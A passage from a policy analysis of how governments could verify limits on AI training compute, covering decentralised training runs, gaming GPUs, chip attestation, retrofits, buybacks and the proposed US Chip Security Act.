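This loss makes the model less capable without lowering the number of FLOP counted toward a fixed threshold. A run that wastes five sixths of its operations reaches 10²⁵ FLOP as soon as an efficient run on equally fast chips would, but the resulting model would only be as capable as one trained with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single data centre. A regulator who used the threshold to identify dangerous models would therefore overestimate the capability of a model trained on a scattered network.

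The finished models suggest that training across a few dozen sites loses much less than that. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens in a data centre. Covenant-72B did worse on some common-sense tests, and Lidin and colleagues caution that differences in training data affect these comparisons. The 40-billion-parameter Consilience scored only 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, so a run's total compute is a poor guide to quality when the methods are this new.

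Covenant-72B matched LLaMA-2, which had come out more than two years earlier, in 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

### The gap to frontier training runs

Covenant-72B began training on 12 September 2025, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*. Grok 4, released that July, took about a thousand times as much compute. In December 2025, Epoch AI also estimated the gap at about a thousandfold. It found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

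The runs published in 2026 don't fit that trend. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B. If the largest models of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as one commentator estimates, they used about 2,700 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so the gap has widened. A single large project could reverse this, since setting a record takes little hardware. The 160 B200s in Covenant-72B's basic set-up would fit in 20 servers.

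Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth won't be the main limit. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques, and the others might together allow far larger runs. The harder problem is gathering enough chips. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have spent around $30 billion on equipment, which would pay for a data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these two networks that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

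The Folding@home comparison matters more for a fixed threshold than for the frontier. Its volunteers once supplied enough computing power to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under two months, although protein simulation needs much less communication than training. At the speed per machine of the Pluralis-8B run, a network would need roughly 14,000 machines to reach the threshold in 90 days, about 134 times as many as that run used. If they all had RTX 4090s, it would need about 32,000. That is a tiny fraction of the gaming cards in use, but hundreds of times as many as any public run has coordinated.

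Scattered cards can more easily do other AI work, such as generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. A machine can generate rollouts for minutes without contacting the others, and it needs only enough memory to run the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines around the world to generate rollouts for a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, these machines supplied four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model.

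Adapting an existing model also takes far less compute than training a new one. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) sped up such training more than 40-fold over connections of about 200 Mbit/s by compressing the network traffic, and matched the quality of uncompressed training. A group with gaming cards could therefore do more by adapting a strong open model than by training one from scratch.

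### Gaming cards in data centres

Most of the gaming cards contributed to Pluralis-8B were probably in servers rather than home computers. The contributors' machines had a median of 504 GB of system memory, and few home computers have even a quarter of that. Some also had download speeds of several gigabits a second. Avraham and colleagues mention an outage at a "compute provider" as one possible reason why many machines left at the same time.

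Workshops in China have rebuilt RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount, and fitted them with coolers suited to tightly packed servers. A rebuilt card can hold twice as large a piece of a model, but it still has no NVLink, so it suits inference and fine-tuning small models better than large training runs.

Researchers also use gaming cards widely. In Air Street Press' index, mentions of the RTX 4090 in AI papers rose 9% in 2026 to 6,557, about 13% of all chip mentions. Mentions of the older RTX 3090 fell 23%, so gaming cards seem to fall out of use in research much as data-centre chips do, except that new gaming models keep replacing them.

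A few thousand gaming cards in one building pose a different problem for a verifier than the same cards spread across a few thousand homes. The building has an owner, a power contract and a lease, and an inspector can visit it much like any other data centre. But a register limited to products sold for data centres would not include its cards.

### Monitoring without entering people's homes

A verifier could in principle require monitoring software on every powerful graphics card. But the computers containing these cards also hold their owners' messages, photographs and work, and almost none of them will ever help train a large model. A government that could see what hundreds of millions of private computers were running could easily use that access for purposes other than AI policy.

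Baker and colleagues avoid this by limiting their proposals to "large-scale" compute, meaning enough to occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They argue that a much lower limit would intrude on consumer hardware, and that a high one reduces the scope for government overreach. They also favor a high limit because verification often relies on random samples and approximate measurements, which may not distinguish a small violation from noise. They suggest that a practical limit might be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips.

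Baker and colleagues base their limit on computing power, and it includes chips spread over many locations. If 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 H100s, a network would need about 15,000 such cards to match 5,000 H100s. None of the public runs comes close to that size. Baker and colleagues don't tie the definition to today's best chips, because future consumer hardware may match what only industry can buy now.

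The definition counts chips as a cluster only if a single entity controls them, which is a poor fit for volunteer networks. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the machines in their system, but Pluralis decided who could join, checked that contributors ran unmodified software, assigned each machine to a stage and kept a database of accounts. A rule could require such an organiser to declare the run, and the verifier could then examine the organiser's records without inspecting anyone's computer.

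That would not work for a secret network or one with no organiser. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centres suit AI governance because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies, and training over the internet weakens both advantages. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement depends on finding large data centres, decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate. If a government chooses not to monitor private computers, people can train models up to some size without its knowledge, and that size will increase as gaming cards and training methods improve.

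## Ways to handle chips that cannot attest

If private computers are left unmonitored, their owners don't have to do anything, but the verifier gets no evidence about those computers. A verifier can ask more of owners whose chips are in data centres. These owners could change settings, accept instruments in their buildings, fit extra hardware or give up the chips, in order from least to most burdensome. All four options require the verifier to know who has the chips.

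### Exempting small quantities

A verifier that exempts some chips accepts that their owners could use them for a forbidden training run. The largest run that could escape notice sets the minimum detectable run size. Lawmakers can choose this size and work backwards. If the largest run they are willing to miss is *F*, each actor may have at most this many unmonitored chips:

*N* = *F* ÷ (*a* × *u* × *T*)

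Here *a* is a chip's peak speed, *u* is the fraction of that speed that a real run achieves, and *T* is the length of the run. The table assumes H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

| Largest run the verifier can miss (FLOP) | H100s, if the run lasts 90 days | H100s, if it lasts nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 110 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 11,000 |

A government that wants one forbidden model may be willing to wait, so the last column is the safer guide.

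The limit has to cover everything the actor could combine, including hidden chips and unexplained time on monitored ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s accounts for 97% of its chip-hours. The other 3% is equivalent to 3,000 H100s working full time, which could perform 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Unexplained time at one large site with good records could therefore use up nearly all of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit.

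The same report considers exempting data centres that have only a few AI chips, once inspectors confirm the owners' reported counts. But low-communication training lets many small sites work together. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, if they lost no efficiency to slow links. The report concludes that against a well-resourced state, a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Applying the exemption per owner rather than per site would make it harder to exploit, though a government could still direct many nominally separate owners.

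An exemption meant to keep some capability out of reach also has to shrink as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency triples each year, a limit of 3,200 H100s would have to fall to about 120 after three years to rule out the same model. Owners would then face monitoring for clusters that were exempt when they bought them, so lawmakers should announce the schedule of reductions in advance.

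Exempting chips that cannot attest is cheap and needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues already exempt smaller users through their "large-scale" limit, which corresponds to a minimum of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Switching on features that chips already have

Many Hopper chips could attest if their owners changed some settings, though some owners would need new servers first. New firmware might add abilities to other chips. Petrie and Aarne rank firmware and software changes as the fastest to deploy because they require no manufacturing. But these changes rely on whatever security the chip already has.

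The manufacturer usually has to sign the new firmware, or secure boot will reject it. A determined owner might still get unsigned firmware past that check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

Petrie and Aarne describe an ambitious use of firmware in which a chip would need regular authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. The regulator would renew it only after auditors had seen evidence that the owner was following the rules. On a chip already in service, this works only if the owner installs the new firmware. An owner who plans to cheat has a strong reason not to, so the verifier would still need inspectors to find the chips without it.

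Verification software can also run on the CPUs that manage the accelerators. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing ways for a CPU's protected environment to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Such a record could give a verifier some evidence about work on a GPU that has no key. But it would be weaker than a record from an attested GPU, because nothing would prove which GPU was attached or protect the data on it.

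On 30 November 2026, as part of an expansion of its export-control programme, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its existing free monitoring service (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and judges whether they are at authorised sites partly from the delay in their communications. That is just over 1% of the 8.5 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold by late 2025.

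The delay limits how far away a machine can be because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives within one millisecond, the machine is at most 100 kilometres away. An owner can add delay but can't remove it, so the test can confirm that a machine is near a known server but can't show where a missing one is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. It also notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

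A location test on a chip without a usable key shows only that some machine answered. If the chip does have a usable key, an attacker who extracted it could still send signed replies from a different machine at the approved site.

Nvidia can impose such conditions because its chips are scarce. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the company also asks neoclouds who their customers are before it allocates any chips. Nvidia could require customers to turn on attestation in their older chips before it supplies new ones. That would put no pressure on owners who have stopped buying from Nvidia or who cannot buy from it because of export rules.

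### Monitoring from outside the chip

Inspectors can learn about a chip that has no key by measuring its activity from outside. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors, which record quantities such as power use. In principle, both could cover A100s, V100s and even gaming cards, if the verifier can enter the building that houses them.

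When analog sensors monitor a site, the operator declares its jobs and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen parts of them on a separate cluster that both sides trust. Matching results are evidence that the declared work took place. The verifier then checks whether the declared jobs account for all the computing that the sensor readings suggest the site did.

The sample of work that the verifier re-runs can be small. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s hides a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP by describing it falsely. The run occupies about 3.2% of the site's chips. If the verifier re-runs 71 random pieces of work of equal size, it has a 90% chance of picking at least one that was falsely described.

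An operator is harder to catch if it exaggerates how long its declared jobs take. If the chips achieve 50% of their peak speed but the operator reports 40%, the jobs need only four fifths of the reported time. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s could perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the spare fifth. Re-running samples would confirm that the declared jobs were real, and a power meter would show a busy site, as declared. Baker and colleagues therefore list a related research problem: estimating the best speed a given cluster could reach on a given job and the power it should draw.

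They list other unsolved problems. An operator might design code and data to fool a partial re-run. The same AI calculation can also give slightly different results when repeated, so it is hard to tell whether a mismatch comes from this variation or from a false record. Researchers also still have to find a way to show, from data intercepted by network taps, that a cluster did only the work its operator claimed.

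The trusted cluster is itself an obstacle. The operator must trust it not to leak the code, data and models it handles, and the verifier must trust that the operator hasn't rigged it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this a lot to ask of rival states. It also doubts that a verifier could identify training from power use alone if a state tried to disguise it, although temporary access to the code would help by providing correctly labelled examples.

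A simpler measure is to limit the data that can flow between groups of chips. The same report gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the text of an inference service but not training gradients. Inspectors would need physical access to install and watch the links, but they wouldn't need to see any code. According to the report, engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology. A group of 128 H100s could still train a model on its own, but in 90 days it would perform only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

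If each chip in the group generates 1,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, the outside link needs to carry about 4 megabits a second. At that rate, a full 288 GB update to Covenant-72B would take almost a week to send, and one of its compressed 2 GB updates would take 67 minutes. Covenant-72B's sites exchanged updates roughly every 20 minutes, so the limit would slow a run of that kind considerably without ruling it out, particularly if the sites trained for longer between exchanges. The limit also would not stop the chips from generating rollouts for reinforcement learning, because rollouts are text.

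Some outside monitoring could start immediately. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need little new technology and can also lead a verifier to a hidden site. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

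Much of the burden of outside monitoring would fall on owners, who would lose secrecy and have their work interrupted. The equipment is hard to price because engineers have not yet designed suitable sensors or built trusted clusters.

### Adding hardware to chips already in service

A retrofit adds the missing security to the machine instead of the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider several places for their rule-checking processor, which would work alongside a protective enclosure:

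- Outside the accelerator, where it measures something such as power. The team behind the proposal has a prototype of this kind. It is the least invasive choice, and the processor learns the least from it.
- In a spare expansion slot, where it could read the GPU's memory directly. A skilled attacker might feed it false data on the way. Nvidia's confidential computing currently blocks such reading, so a verifier can't combine this choice with switching that mode on unless Nvidia changes it.
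- In place of the network card or the chip that manages the server's hardware. A modified network card would sit directly in the path of the accelerator's data, so the verifier wouldn't have to trust the accelerator itself. Petrie and Aarne think that an outside company might be able to build one without the GPU maker's help.

The right enclosure depends on what the owner is promising. If the verifier wants a reliable account of past work, tampering only has to leave visible damage, because inspectors will find it later. That is not enough for a promise about future work, because a state might openly abandon an agreement and tear out the devices. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when it detects an attack.

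Retrofitted devices are easier to separate from a chip than built-in parts, and someone could divert accelerators before the devices are installed. The retrofit also has to reach nearly every chip. Colossus 1 has 200,000 Hopper GPUs, and if 1.6% of them had no device, those GPUs (about 3,200) could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the scheme. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion, so these percentages would amount to $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion, $6 billion, and $24 billion. These are estimates of how much a retrofit could cost before owners resisted it, and the actual cost may be higher or lower.

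*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of such a device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the strongest versions would need newly designed hardware next to the chip. Petrie and Aarne think retrofits would be particularly useful in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest generation, where new chips could take a very long time to displace the old ones.

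### Retrofitting compared with waiting

The alternative is to build the security into new chips and wait for them to replace the world's stock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to five years for this, which is shorter than Petrie and Aarne's estimate for frontier use. If replacement took two years, a retrofit that was still in testing would have gained nothing, but if it took five, the retrofit could cover existing chips for up to three years, minus installation time.

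Installation could take a long time, because the number of chips that need the retrofit keeps growing until factories switch to a design that doesn't. The table starts with the late-2025 stock of 20.7 million chips and projects it forward at the growth rates used earlier, 1.54-fold a year in the number of chips and 2.5-fold a year in H100e, assuming no retirements.

| Years from late 2025 until factories switch | Chips to retrofit (millions) | Share of those chips sold after late 2025 | Share of their H100e sold after late 2025 |
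|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32 | 35% | 60% |
| 2 | 49 | 58% | 84% |
| 3 | 76 | 73% | 94% |

A three-year delay is realistic, since Petrie and Aarne cite that figure for a major change to a chip's design. By then, nearly three quarters of the chips needing a retrofit would have been sold after the work began. On these projections, sales add 11 million chips in the first year, 17 million in the second and 27 million in the third, so a retrofit programme that handled 10 million a year would fall further behind each year.

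Changing new designs early is therefore worth more than retrofitting quickly, even though it does nothing for chips already sold. A cheaper step would be to require new servers to leave room for a security device, even before its design is finished. Petrie and Aarne point out that each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 rack has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty. Once the device is ready, crews could add it during ordinary maintenance, starting with the largest clusters.

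### Gathering, buying back or destroying old chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes centralising existing AI chips as well as tracking them. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and if the chips were in fewer countries, fewer governments would have to agree to inspections. The report lists this second effect as an advantage of export controls.

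Owners can keep their chips even if the chips are centralised. A university could send its A100s to an inspected data centre and use them over the internet, and the verifier could count the chips and install sensors there. But gathering old chips also removes one obstacle to misusing them, the slow links between scattered sites. An actor with a thousand A100s in each of a hundred cities has to cope with those links, while the same 100,000 chips in one building could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Whoever controls the site could expel the inspectors and use the whole cluster, so centralising makes sense only where the verifier trusts the host government or could respond quickly.

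Destroying a chip produces the most lasting evidence, because an inspector who checks its serial number and watches a machine shred it never has to monitor it again. But the evidence covers only that chip, so an owner could hand over 9,000 A100s and keep another 5,000 that were never registered.

Buying chips back would give owners a reason to come forward. Epoch AI assumes a new A100 costs $10,000 to $15,000, so buying back the 1.02 million A100s and A800s sold since 2022 would cost $10 billion to $15 billion at new prices. Used chips should be cheaper, but rising rental prices in 2026 have led owners to want more for them, and a large buyback would raise prices further by making the remaining chips scarcer. A general buyback of Hopper chips is very hard to imagine, because replacing them would cost $120 billion.

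A badly designed buyback could also fail in more ordinary ways. Owners would offer broken chips first, so the buyer would have to test each one. Some sellers would spend the money on faster chips, which helps only if the new chips attest. A government keeping A100s for a secret project won't sell at any price, so a buyback would mainly reduce the number of chips that government could later acquire from others.

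Buybacks are most useful for small collections of chips that are expensive to inspect and easy to resell. They could start as soon as a government had the money and a way to confirm that the chips were destroyed.

### What the law requires of chips already sold

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He had not signalled support before (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than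 half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on chips before export, starting within 180 days. A later version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), allows a year and would let the Commerce Department accept regular audits at the buyer's site, regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks based on signal delay. The text Congress finally votes on may differ.

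Under the June version, the duty begins when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An owner who keeps a chip where it is would have no new duty. Selling it to another company in the same country could trigger the duty, so the Act would gradually cover some old chips as owners resell them.

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record of each chip's location and user. The wording doesn't limit these powers to chips exported after the Act takes effect, so they also cover earlier exports. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises an earlier version of the Act for making these records optional, because the records could later help to verify a treaty on AI.

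The amendment's exclusions matter just as much for old chips. It bars any requirement for chips inside the United States, which holds most of the world's AI compute. It also excludes products neither designed nor marketed for data centres, which include most gaming cards. The department cannot require location checks that need physical changes to a chip, or features that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. A compulsory retrofit like Petrie and Aarne's would therefore need a different law.

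Rehman also objects that audits need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move chips beforehand, and that improved security mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

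Even if the Act works perfectly, it would only show that a chip was where it should be, and a chip at an approved address can still be used to train a forbidden model. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes the Act's purpose as preventing smuggling.

Another US rule already applies to chips regardless of their age or date of sale, because it depends on what a data centre does with them now. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply, as Faisal reports. If the points follow the usual US export-control measure, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of each operation, the limit is about 760 H100s or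 2,400 A100s. A rule on training could similarly require anyone who operates more than a certain amount of compute to accept monitoring.

### Who should pay

The case for charging owners is that they profit from the chips and decide what to do with them. Operators of large clusters could probably afford it, since A100s still earn far more than they cost to run and a 5% surcharge is small compared with the price of a GPU. If the public paid instead, companies would have less reason to choose chips that a verifier can check, and owners might delay cheap changes in the hope of a subsidy.

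Owners can reply that they bought a legal product and broke no rules. Some had no real choice, since Nvidia steered A100 customers towards boards without the security chip during a shortage. The costs would also fall unevenly, because only some H100 owners would need new processors. If the monitoring is meant to protect the public from dangerous models, taxpayers benefit from it as much as anyone.

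Cost also affects whether owners come forward. Verifiers have the most difficulty with chips they don't know about, and owners have a reason to keep quiet if compliance is expensive. Paying them to register old chips would encourage them to declare those chips. This is an argument for using public money to cover the costs for chips sold before a rule takes effect, at least for small owners, and for charging buyers for chips sold afterwards. Manufacturers could pay for firmware updates, since in most cases only they can sign them. The case for subsidising the largest operators is weaker, because their data centres are hard to hide and they can spread the cost over far more chips.
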